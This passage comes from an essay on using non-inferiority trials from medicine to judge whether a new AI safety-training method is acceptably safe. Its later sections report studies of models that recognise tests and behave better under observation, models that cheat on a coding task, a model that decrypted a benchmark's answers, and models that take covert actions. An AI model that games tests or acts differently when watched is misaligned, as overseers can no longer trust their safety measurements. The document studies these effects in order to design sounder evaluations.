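| Asthma inhalers, children | 2.675 | 43 |
| Asthma inhalers, adults and adolescents | 2.0 | 87 |
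| Diabetes drugs, before approval | 1.8 | 122 |
| Celecoxib against one comparator | 1.33 | 517 |
| Diabetes drugs, after approval | 1.3 | 611 |

It is hard to see why a larger increase in hospital admissions would be more acceptable in children than in adults, but the wider limit halves the number of events the trial needs. Feasibility probably influenced the diabetes limits too, since showing a ratio below 1.8 takes a fifth of the events needed to show one below 1.3.

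Test requests are cheap, so developers have less reason to loosen a margin for this purpose. For harms that show up only in real use, they might still copy the two-stage rule, starting with a small release under a wider margin and applying a tighter margin once they have more data. PRECISION's limit on the estimate itself is also worth copying. In the earlier example with 50,000 requests per arm, B passed at a margin of 1 point even though the data showed that it was less safe than A. By FDA's reasoning about the estimate of 1.5, developers should look more closely at that result before approving B.

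### Margins in AI research

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, half of them with an AI code assistant. The assistant would pass the trial if students using it produced at most 10% more security bugs per line of code than those without it. The researchers took the 10% limit from medical studies, where it is common. They acknowledged that security researchers had no agreed threshold and that any choice involves a value judgement.

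For severe bugs, the non-inferiority test gave p = 0.04 in functions that compiled and p = 0.06 in functions that also passed basic tests. Neither would meet the 0.025 threshold used in drug trials. The assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line on average, but they had 6% more per function that compiled (2.21, against 2.09 for the unassisted students). Sandoval and colleagues concluded that the assistant introduced no new security risks, which is a stronger claim than the one they tested, that assisted students had at most 10% more severe bugs.

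*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* applies a 2-point margin to a detector of AI-generated speech, which is stricter than the 3.5-, 8- and 12-point margins of the three drug trials it cites. But the 8-point margin was for a rise in repeat antibiotic treatment, which is little help in deciding how large a rise in missed voice fraud is tolerable. The detector was right 98.7% of the time for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for those from the west. These rates count as equivalent under the 2-point margin, although errors were roughly three-quarters more common for western speakers.

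Two other papers base their margins on the precision of their measurements. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* chose a margin of 2 points because, with 2,000 test items, that was about the smallest difference it could rule out. It acknowledges that this margin does not reflect how serious the consequences of errors are, and says that users should choose a smaller one if a wrong action would have serious consequences for them.

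In *Operon-S1*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model that guides a biomedical agent lowers the agent's scores. They ran the unguided agent several times on each benchmark and set the margin at 2.8σ/√*R*, where σ is the standard deviation of its average score between rounds and *R* is the number of rounds. On one benchmark, two rounds agreed so closely that the margin was 0.23 points, while on another it was 2.8 points. This rule allows a larger loss on noisier benchmarks, although the noise doesn't make that loss less important. Even with the 2.8-point margin, a control that never intervened failed the test because the benchmark had only 50 tasks. Its score changed by −3.0 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +2.3.

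*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* sets the non-inferiority margin at half of the comparator's effect, or two standard errors if that is larger. The comparator is an image generator trained with an outside judge that scores every image. It scored 56.0 on one benchmark, against 44.9 for a version trained without outside scores, so the margin was 5.55 points. However, the generator had scored 49.5 before training, and training without outside scores made it worse. Half of the effect measured from that starting point would be only 3.25 points. Both baselines are defensible, but the first gives a margin about 70% larger.

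Applied to method A, with its harmful compliance rate of 2.0%, the five rules would allow very different rates for B.

| Source | Margin | Basis | Highest rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 10% of the control's rate | custom in medical studies | 2.2% |
| *Confidence Is Not a Promise* | 2 points | measurement precision | 4.0% |
| *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* | 2 points | comparison with drug trials | 4.0% |
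| Hou and colleagues | 0.23 and 2.8 points | noise between rounds | 2.2% and 4.8% |
| *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* | half of the effect | preserved fraction | 21% |

None of these margins is based on an estimate of how much the extra errors would harm people. That omission matters little when researchers compare accuracy or image quality, but it would matter a great deal for a safety margin. The EMA considers it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin so that a trial of feasible size can meet it. If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, investigators should admit that they cannot show non-inferiority.

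### From a margin to a number of harmful answers

A developer can estimate what a margin would mean in practice by multiplying four quantities:

extra harm per day = requests per day × share that are harmful × extra failure rate × severity

If users send a billion requests a day and 0.1% of them (a million) are harmful, a loss of 1 percentage point means 10,000 more harmful answers every day. B's observed loss of 0.3 points would mean 3,000, and the upper end of its interval, 0.87 points, would mean 8,700.

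Severity is the average damage a harmful answer does. Many harmful answers do no damage, because the user was only curious or could have found the same information elsewhere. Suppose one in 10,000 leads to a serious incident that would not have happened otherwise. A loss of 1 point would then cause one extra serious incident a day, or 365 a year.

The same calculation can also convert a tolerable amount of harm into a margin. If the developer decides that 10 extra serious incidents a year is the most it could defend, the margin is 10/(365 × 1,000,000 × 0.0001), or about 0.027 percentage points. With both methods at 2.0%, a trial would need about 5.5 million requests per arm to exclude a loss of that size. Going back to a margin of 1 point because only 5,000 requests per arm are feasible would go against EMA's advice.

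The severity estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. The same tolerance gives a margin of 2.7 points if one harmful answer in a million leads to a serious incident, but 0.0027 points if one in 1,000 does. A developer should therefore publish the range of margins that its estimates support and explain its choice within that range. The EMA suggests looking at differences that earlier trials judged irrelevant and consulting experts or patient representatives. For a language model, the closest equivalent to patient representatives would be people its harmful answers might hurt, such as victims of fraud.

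The test set has to resemble the harmful requests that users send, or a 1-point loss in the trial will not mean a 1-point loss in production. A margin based on a fixed number of incidents also has to be halved if usage doubles after the trial, because the number of extra harmful answers doubles too.

The calculation also treats each request separately, but a determined user will try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, a user who makes 100 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer when the failure rate is 2%, and a 95% chance when it is 3%. Neither method offers much protection against such users, so the developer should base the margin on the chance of success within a realistic number of attempts.

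### Differences and ratios

A rise from 2% to 3% is an increase of 1 percentage point, or 50%. The developer could state the margin as a difference of 1 percentage point or as a ratio of 1.5. The two margins allow the same rate for B only when A's rate is exactly 2%.

| A's rate | Limit for B, margin of 1 point | Limit for B, ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 30% |
| 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.15% |
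| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.015% |

A margin set as a difference in failure rates corresponds directly to the number of people affected. A margin of 1 percentage point always allows 10,000 more harmful answers per million harmful requests. A ratio of 1.5 allows 100,000 more if the current method, A, fails on 20% of those requests, but only 50 more if A fails on 0.01%. However, a fixed difference is a poor safeguard for rare harms. If A fails on 0.01% of requests, the new method, B, could fail about 100 times as often and still be within the 1-point margin.

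Even at 2%, the two margins can lead to different verdicts because the trial gives only an estimate of A's rate. Suppose 115 of 5,000 responses are harmful after B and 100 of 5,000 after A, a ratio of 1.15. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/115 + 1/100 − 2/5,000), or about 0.135, which gives a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.499. B barely passes the ratio margin of 1.5. It easily passes the difference margin of 1 percentage point, because the 95% interval for the difference ends at 0.87 points. With one more harmful response after B, it would have failed on the ratio and still passed on the difference.

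A practical advantage of a ratio is that it stays the same when an automated grader misses the same share of harmful answers from each model. If the grader misses half, the measured difference is half of the true one. For a test set that mixes common and rare failures, the developer could require B to meet both margins, so that the difference limits extra failures where they are common and the ratio limits them where they are rare.

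### Why one margin cannot cover every kind of harm

In an overall rate, an insulting joke and instructions for a biological weapon each count as one harmful answer. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 test requests concern biological weapons, and A refuses all of them. If B's 15 additional failures are all in this group, B helps with 30% of these requests. Its overall rate is still 2.3%, and it passes at a margin of 1 point.

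The developer therefore needs a separate margin for each level of severity. The next table divides a million harmful requests a day into three severity groups, each with an invented tolerance. It also gives the number of test requests each arm needs for 90% power if both methods have the same true rate.

| Kind of harm | Requests per day | A's rate | Extra failures tolerated | Margin (points) | Test requests per arm |
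|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, such as insults | 900,000 | 2% | 9,000 a day | 1 | 4,100 |
| Serious, such as fraud | 99,000 | 0.5% | 99 a day | 0.1 | 105,000 |
| Catastrophic, such as biological weapons | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 100 days | 0.001 | 21 million |

A developer could run the first trial in an afternoon and could perhaps manage the second, but not the third, because nobody can write 21 million distinct and realistic requests about biological weapons. If B never failed, the developer could show that it is within the margin with about 370,000 requests to B alone, but that is still far more than any such test set contains.

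For catastrophic harms, the trial can detect a large deterioration but cannot show that any deterioration is small enough to tolerate. The developer therefore needs other evidence and safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers however the model was trained. If the three groups were merged into one average, the new method would pass, but the trial still would not show that any deterioration on catastrophic harms was tolerable.

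### A margin of zero

When a harm would be catastrophic, one option is to accept no loss of safety. The non-inferiority margin is then zero, which makes the trial a superiority trial.

There is a reasonable case for a zero margin. If an extra failure could kill thousands of people, a cheaper training run is a poor reason to risk one. A zero margin also prevents small losses from accumulating over successive releases.

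If B must be shown to be safer than A, a method exactly as safe as A would pass only about one trial in 40, and adding requests would not help. A second model trained with A itself would have the same difficulty on average, so the rule would stop the developer from updating a model even with its trusted method. When A already refuses nearly every harmful request, B also has almost no room to be safer.

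Hou and colleagues use a workable compromise to decide when a retrained version of their small model may replace the old one. On questions where simple hand-written rules score at most 95%, the new version must be demonstrably more accurate than the old one. On the remaining questions, where there is little room for improvement, its measured accuracy may fall by at most 1 percentage point. This limit applies to the estimate alone, without accounting for its uncertainty. With the minimum of 200 test cases, it allows a net loss of two correct answers.

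For catastrophic requests, a developer could apply a similar rule to the observed results. If A refused a request and B answered it, the developer would halt the release until someone had examined the case. Even if no such case appears in 300 requests, the upper limit on the share of new failures is about 1.2%, so the rule does not prove that B is safe enough. It does catch obvious deterioration without requiring B to beat a nearly perfect record.

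### The ethical objection to accepting worse treatment

Garattini and Bertele (2007) argued in *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests* that investigators should not run such trials. They believed that a trial designed only to show that a drug is not much worse offers patients no advantage and mainly serves the company that wants to sell it. They doubted that many patients would take part if the consent form said plainly that the new drug might be less effective or less safe than the one they could already get.

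Defenders of non-inferiority trials reply that a drug can benefit patients in ways the main outcome does not measure. Bivalirudin caused less major bleeding than the standard drugs, and some patients would accept a slightly higher risk of another heart procedure in return. A second effective drug also helps people who cannot tolerate the first, and may lower the price of both. And the expected loss may be zero even when the margin allows for some loss.

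These replies justify a trial only if the new drug really is cheaper or easier to take, and the margin is small enough that an informed patient would not refuse.

For a language model, consent is not an issue while the trial uses only test prompts. The objection becomes stronger than it is in medicine once the developer releases the model, because users can no longer choose A. People who never use the model may also be harmed by its answers without having consented to the risk.

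Requiring superiority would still leave ethical problems. If A refuses many legitimate questions about medicines or abuse, keeping it also harms people. A ban on non-inferiority trials would keep A in use even if a new method were just as safe and refused fewer of these questions.

### Whether gains elsewhere can buy a wider margin

A developer who expects B to be cheaper or more helpful may want to accept a larger loss of safety. EMA does not allow this when investigators plan a trial, because the expected advantage may never appear. It can accept a modest loss in the final decision if the trial has shown a meaningful advantage elsewhere. The developer should therefore set the safety margin as if B had no other advantages, test the expected gains separately, and then weigh any loss of safety against the gains the trial has shown.

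*Confidence Is Not a Promise* offers a simple way to do this weighing. It compares rules for when a model should act alone and when it should ask a person to review its decision. If a stricter rule causes 20 more reviews for each wrong action it prevents, it is worthwhile only when a wrong action is worse than 20 extra reviews. The paper notes that which error is worse depends on what the system does, and that whoever is accountable for the system should decide.

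Suppose B causes 3,000 more harmful answers a day but 60,000 fewer needless refusals. B then avoids 20 refusals for each extra harmful answer, so it is preferable only if one harmful answer does less damage than 20 needless refusals. At the upper end of the interval, with 8,700 more harmful answers, B avoids about 7 refusals for each one. Many people would accept either ratio if the harmful answers were insults, but they might accept neither if the answers helped with fraud.

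A single exchange rate also does not show who gains and who loses. With bivalirudin, the same patient gets the benefit and bears the risk, so a doctor can discuss the trade-off with them. When a model helps a user commit fraud, the user benefits and the victim is harmed. Lower training costs benefit the developer, and fewer refusals benefit legitimate users, but neither compensates the victim.

Gains should therefore count most when they go to the people who bear the loss. For example, a loss might be reasonable to accept if the new model sometimes gives users poor advice about their own health but more often gives them useful advice that a model trained with A would have withheld. Savings on computing power are a much weaker reason to accept a loss, unless the developer commits to spending them on something that reduces the same harm.

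### An absolute limit instead of a comparison

Some would reject the comparison with A and instead require every model to stay below a maximum risk set by the developer. Victims of fraud care how often B helps criminals, not whether it is worse than the previous model. If A is dangerous, B can be non-inferior and just as dangerous, while comparison with an exceptionally safe A may block a method that would be safe enough for any reasonable purpose.

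An absolute limit also takes fewer requests to test. To show that B's harmful compliance rate is below 3% when it is really 2%, the developer needs about 2,100 requests to one model. Testing a 1-point margin takes about 4,100 requests to each of two models. In the running example, B's rate has a 95% interval from 1.9% to 2.7%, so B would meet a limit of 3% but not one of 2.5%.

An absolute limit on the harmful compliance rate is hard to interpret because the rate depends on the test. The same model could score 2% on one test and 10% on another with harder requests or a stricter grader. Comparing two models on the same requests with the same grader removes part of this problem. An absolute limit also requires someone to decide what maximum rate is tolerable, and the estimates of severity behind that decision are no better than those used to set a margin.

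*Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives an example of how an absolute standard can fail when conditions change. It set a commercial decision model to act alone only when the model was confident enough to be right at least 95% of the time. The paper chose the confidence threshold on English data, then tested it on 51 other combinations of language and region, and the model met the 95% standard in only 8 of them.

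Medical regulators use both kinds of judgement. EMA states that meeting a non-inferiority margin does not guarantee a favourable decision, because regulators also assess the drug's overall benefits and risks. The diabetes rule likewise required the overall benefits and risks to support approval, whatever the risk ratio. Hou and colleagues combine both. Their rule requires a new version to be more accurate than the old one and to keep the average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy to at most 10 points.

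The developer could require that B's harmful compliance rate be below 3% and less than 1 percentage point above A's. These two requirements conflict when A exceeds the absolute limit. Suppose new attacks raise A's rate to 6% while B's is 4%. B exceeds the 3% limit, but rejecting it would leave the more dangerous model in service. The developer should then either withdraw A or replace it with B as a temporary improvement. In either case, the developer should not treat B as safe just because it beat A.

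## Whether the test can detect a less safe method

A non-inferiority margin of 1 percentage point gives no protection if the trial would miss a loss of 5 points. Statisticians call a trial's ability to detect a real difference between treatments its assay sensitivity. A drug trial can lose assay sensitivity if many patients in both groups stop taking their tablets, because the groups will then have similar results even if one drug works better.

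Poor assay sensitivity hides real differences between the methods. This gives investigators a strong reason to be careful in a superiority trial, where they hope to show a benefit. In a non-inferiority trial they hope to rule out a loss, so carelessness helps them. EMA calls this difference between the trials crucial. It warns that even unsystematic mistakes make a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, and that doubtful assay sensitivity may make a trial impossible to interpret.

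A developer could unintentionally benefit from a test that is too easy. If all 5,000 test requests were so crude that any model with some safety training would refuse them, A and B would both score 0%. B would then pass at a margin of 1 percentage point, even if it complied with 20% of the harmful requests that real users send.

### Errors by the grader

Developers usually have another language model decide which answers are harmful. Two numbers describe how well such a grader works. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. If a model's true harmful compliance rate is *p*, the share of its answers that the grader flags is

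(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p* + (1 − specificity)

as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the first factor is 0.75 and the last term is 5 percentage points. The grader would flag 6.5% of A's answers, although only 2.0% are harmful.

If the grader is equally accurate for both models, the 5 points cancel when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, but the measured difference is still only 0.75 times the true difference. A true loss of 1.2 points therefore appears as 0.9 points, which is below the 1-point margin.

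Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested a grader on known good and subtly harmful answers to 200 medical questions. It passed every good answer but flagged only 77% of the harmful ones. Kaplan argues that a grader's errors cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, as long as the errors stay the same. That is a fair argument for detecting that something has changed, but a non-inferiority trial has to measure the size of the change, and this grader would understate any increase in harmful answers by 23%.

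Collecting more data makes the problem worse. The table shows how often B would wrongly pass with a 1-point margin if it were truly 1.2 points worse than A.

| Requests per arm | Perfect grader | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 50,000 | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 500,000 | under 0.01% | 50% |

A larger trial would reject B more often with a perfect grader, but it passes B more often with the imperfect one because the interval narrows around 0.9 points.

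The usual correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, solves the formula above for *p*. For a difference between two models, this means dividing the measured difference by 0.75. The standard error must also be divided by 0.75, and it was already larger than with a perfect grader because about three-quarters of the flagged answers are false alarms. With 5,000 requests per arm, the corrected interval for the difference between A and B runs from −1.00 to +1.60 points, compared with −0.27 to +0.87 for a perfect grader. B no longer passes, and the developer would need about 26,000 requests per arm to match the precision of a perfect grader.

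These figures assume that the developer knows the grader's accuracy exactly. In practice, it has to be estimated from a sample of answers labelled by people, and a correction based on too few labels can give absurd results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), only three labels were available to estimate specificity on one set of films, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to choose the mix of labelled examples that makes the final interval as short as possible. Harmful answers are scarce in a safety trial, since A gives only about 100. The untreated model gives about 2,000, but they may be more blatant than A's and so easier to recognise.

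A more serious problem arises when the grader is more accurate for one model than for the other. Suppose its specificity is 0.95 for A's answers but 0.96 for B's, perhaps because B's refusals are clearer. The grader then flags 6.5% of A's answers and 5.7% of B's. After a correction that assumes equal accuracy, B appears to be 1.0 point safer than A, when it is really 0.3 points less safe. Because so many answers in this trial are harmless, a 1-point difference in specificity shifts the estimated difference between the models by more than the margin.

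Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of such a reversal. One grader's accuracy on biology questions, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Using the same correction for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each model before trusting any correction.

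Following that advice takes a lot of labeling when harm is rare. To estimate the difference in specificity as precisely as the trial with a perfect grader estimates the difference between A and B, people would have to label about 11,000 harmless answers from each model, which is more than the trial contains.

Having people check every answer the grader flags, about 660 in the running example, takes far less work. This removes the false alarms and leaves 80 confirmed harmful answers from A and 92 from B. The measured difference is then 80% of the true one, and the corrected interval runs from −0.34 to +0.94, so B passes again. The developer must still confirm that the grader catches the same share of harmful answers from both models. This means reading many unflagged answers, because only about one in 200 of them is harmful.

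### When the grader changes between comparisons

A developer who compared A with its predecessor last year may want to reuse A's old score. If the grader has changed since then, part of the measured difference between A and B will come from the change of grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common expectation that newer graders are stricter. They had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, drawn from a collection of 348.

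The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on specially chosen proposals, but the effect on the rest was smaller and uncertain. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments still described each proposal's particular faults.

If a lenient new grader scores only B, B looks safer than it is. If the new grader ranks answers differently from the old one, it may favour the style of one method. If its scores bunch together, as Mistral's did, A and B look alike, and B passes even if it is less safe.

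Zhang and Yang propose checking a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of reference cases. If its scores bunch together, the developer should not use it. If it ranks the cases differently, the developer should regrade old work, and if only the average has moved, an adjustment may be enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, but the check then gave sensible diagnoses for two further pairs of commercial models. The Mistral grader worked normally on code reviews, so a developer needs reference cases made of safety answers, not research proposals.

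In a single trial, the developer can avoid most of this by saving all the answers and grading both arms in one session with one fixed version of the grader. The developer should not tell the grader which method produced which answer.

### Easy and leaked requests

Easy requests in the test set make a loss of safety look smaller. If both models always refuse half of the requests, a true loss of 1.6 points on the other half averages out to 0.8 points over the whole set, and B passes. Harder requests would make the loss easier to detect, but they would need their own non-inferiority margin.

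Test requests that leak become easy over time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening to a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Answers had appeared in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where a model could find them during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the stored answers. A harmful request has no answer to copy, but it can leak into training data next to a refusal, which a model could learn to repeat.

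B's training data are often newer than A's and may contain more of the test. Suppose A complies with 2% of all requests, leaked or new, while B complies with none of the leaked requests and 4% of the new ones. If half of the test has leaked, both models score 2% and the trial shows no difference. On new requests, which are the ones that matter, B's compliance rate is 2 percentage points higher than A's, or twice the margin.

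To prevent this, developers can write new requests after the training data for both methods are final, and keep them private. If they also want to use an old benchmark, they should report its results separately. If the gap between A and B is larger on the new requests than on the old ones, that suggests the old ones have leaked.

### Settings that hide a loss

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators can often shorten this step or switch it off to save money. A trial that tests only one setting can miss a large loss of safety in another.

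Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and a matching model on only correct answers. Both then answered questions about whether they would take resources or access beyond what a task needed. With reasoning off, the harmfully trained model's share of aligned answers was 30 points lower than the other model's. With reasoning on, it was 1.2 points lower (95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 higher), so the harmfully trained model would have passed a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 5 points.

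Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the gap was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when the model could write 256 tokens, or a few sentences, before it answered. Kaplan tested only one reasoning model, and larger ones may behave differently. A developer should still test B at every reasoning setting that customers can choose and require it to pass at each one.

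### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in the trial than it is in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

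Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI studied this in 2025 in their work on training models not to take covert actions, meaning secretly breaking rules or withholding information. They edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed how often the models acted covertly. So when training reduces covert actions in a test, the model may have become more honest or better at noticing tests.

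In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with one extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Difference between versions | 23 points | 46 points |

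The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but the improvement would have looked twice as large in a test that was obviously a test. peralice did the work within days of the model's release, used a single task for this comparison, and calls the results very tentative.

Anthropic has also looked for test recognition inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little detail about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or by how much.

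Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behavior in the same direction. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. Some evidence also suggests that recognition matters little. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

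Counting such statements is an unreliable check, though. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. When they removed every mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 points remained between its behaviour in the two settings. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

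*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of an Anthropic model because too many of the model's responses mentioned that it was being tested.

### When the new method changes how often models recognise tests

Suppose that in real use A's model complies with 2% of harmful requests and B's with 4%, and that both refuse every request they recognise as a test. Recognition makes this difference harder to detect if both models recognise tests equally often, and biases the trial towards B if B's model recognises them more often.

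| Recognised by A's model | Recognised by B's model | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Measured loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | +2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% | +1.0 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.8% | −0.8 |

In the last row, a large trial would declare B superior even though B is twice as likely as A to help a real user do harm. The EMA's reassurance that an insensitive test does not raise the risk of a false claim of superiority therefore doesn't apply when the two arms differ in recognition, and switching to a superiority trial would not solve this problem.

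Training methods change how often models mention being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* examined training checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3.1. The model often mentioned being tested after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. It did so much less after training on pairs of better and worse answers, then more again during reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1 differs from OLMo 3 only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, yet it mentioned being tested nearly twice as often.

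The example answers used for supervised fine-tuning are a likely source of the habit. Among 6,735 safety prompts that two of the training stages shared, 21% of these answers mentioned that the prompt might be a test. A developer who uses a different model to write B's training data could therefore change test recognition by accident.

An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that about 3% to 6% of answers from the models it tested mentioned a test, and that these answers refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often than the rest. If B doubled the share from 3% to 6%, and each mention lowered compliance by 18 points, B's measured compliance rate would fall by 0.54 points, more than half the margin, even if its behavior towards real users did not change. This is probably an overestimate, because suspicious-looking requests cause both more mentions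 and more refusals. However, models may also recognize a test without mentioning it, which could add to the bias.

A developer can reduce the bias by drawing test requests from real conversations and by measuring how well the models in both arms recognize tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a question which reveals one model's ability to spot tests can work poorly on another, so they chose the best questions for each model separately.

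Another easy check is to run both models with and without a line that announces the test, as peralice did. If the line changes the difference between A and B, the developer should not rely on the comparison. If it changes nothing, the models may still have recognised the test without being told. Developers can also alter a model's internal activity to weaken its recognition of tests. In one experiment that Kaplan describes, Hua and colleagues used this technique to make a specially trained model behave in a test as it did with real users.

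### Testing the test with a known difference

None of these checks shows that the trial as a whole would have detected a less safe model. To check this, the developer can add a positive control, a model known to be less safe, and see whether the test detects it. The placebo group serves this purpose in a three-arm drug trial. The EMA expects the established drug to beat placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, and wants investigators to plan this check in the protocol.

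Kaplan built a positive control by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B entirely on subtly harmful medical advice, and compared it with the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning on, the control's rate of aligned answers to questions about taking extra resources was 12 percentage points lower (95% interval 8 to 17). It also refused 62% of harmful requests, compared with 79% for the other version. On questions about accepting human oversight, the control's rate of aligned answers was only slightly lower, at 85.8% compared with 88.5%, and Kaplan treats this result as only suggestive.

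A control can validate one part of a test without validating another. In a preliminary run, the harmful model's score on self-interest fell by about 18 points, but its average across seven kinds of behaviour was only 2.6 points lower, which was within the noise. A developer who sets separate margins for insults, fraud and weapons needs a separate control for each.

Kaplan also ran the opposite check, comparing two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is then zero, so a valid 95% interval should exclude zero about one time in 20. The interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons on self-interest. Developers can run the same check by putting A through the trial twice. If the two runs differ by more than chance would explain, there is a fault in the servers, the settings or the analysis.

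### A control as weak as the margin

Detecting a 12-point difference is weak evidence that a test can detect a 1-point difference. The untreated model is an even weaker control because it is 38 points worse than A. If the grader missed nine in ten harmful answers, the measured gap would still be nearly 4 points, and the developer might conclude that the test worked.

Under a stricter rule, a non-inferiority result would count only if the same test also detected a control that is less safe than A by about the margin. The control would get the same kind and number of requests as B, with the same grader and settings. The test would detect the control if the 95% interval for the control's rate minus A's lay entirely above zero. This rule adapts medical guidance, under which evidence of the established drug's usual effect is enough.

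With a 1-point margin, the control should comply with 3% of harmful requests. Given a perfect grader and 5,000 requests per arm, the trial would detect the control about 89% of the time, and 6,300 requests per arm would raise this to 95%. With the imperfect grader described earlier and 5,000 requests per arm, the trial would detect it only about 32% of the time. Usually missing the control would correctly indicate that the test is not sensitive enough.

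A very large trial could detect that the control is less safe even with a poor grader, so the developer should also check the size of the measured deficit. With 50,000 requests per arm, the imperfect grader would measure the 1-point deficit as about 0.75 points, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.06. The developer could then lower the margin to 0.75 measured points, because a true loss of 1 point appears as about 0.75 on this test.

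The simplest way to make such a control is to mix answers from two models. If the developer replaces a random 2.6% of A's answers (about 130 of 5,000) with answers from the untreated model, the harmful compliance rate rises by 2.6% of the 38-point gap between the two models, or about 1 point. The other answers should come from a fresh run of A on separate requests, because reusing the same answers in both arms would make the control unrealistically easy to detect.

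The size of this deficit is known in advance, but the untreated model's failures may be too obvious to show whether the test can detect subtler ones. A grader that spots plain instructions for fraud may still miss a partial answer that helps a fraudster just as much. The developer can make subtler controls by leaving out some of A's safety training or by fine-tuning A on a small amount of harmful data.

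The amount of harmful data does not reliably predict the resulting deficit. When the model used reasoning, Kaplan found no detectable change on self-interest until harmful answers made up 90% of the training set, at which point aligned answers fell by about 9 points. The developer would therefore have to try several amounts and measure each resulting model's true deficit on a separate set of requests, graded by people. If the trial's grader measured the deficit instead, it would miss the same failures in both the measurement and the trial.

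Neither kind of control shows whether the test works on a model that recognises tests. The untreated model has had no training that would make it behave better when watched, so the trial could detect it easily and still miss a model that behaves better during tests. To cover this case, a developer could train a control model to refuse harmful requests that look like tests and comply with a few of the others. If the trial fails to detect this control, the test requests look too artificial. Even if the trial does detect it, the trial could still miss a model that recognises tests by some other clue.

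The rule also doesn't help when the margin is too small to test, such as the 0.001 points for biological weapons, because a deficit that small would be as hard to detect in the control as in B.

If the test fails to detect that the control is less safe, the developer can't tell from the trial whether B is safe enough. The developer should then improve the requests or the grader and rerun the trial on B, A and the control, keeping A in production in the meantime.

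## Combining safety with other outcomes

A model that refused every request would pass any non-inferiority trial on harmful compliance. Fraser and colleagues point out that it would also get a perfect score on any safety benchmark while being useless. A trial therefore needs to measure at least one other outcome, such as needless refusals or performance on ordinary tasks.

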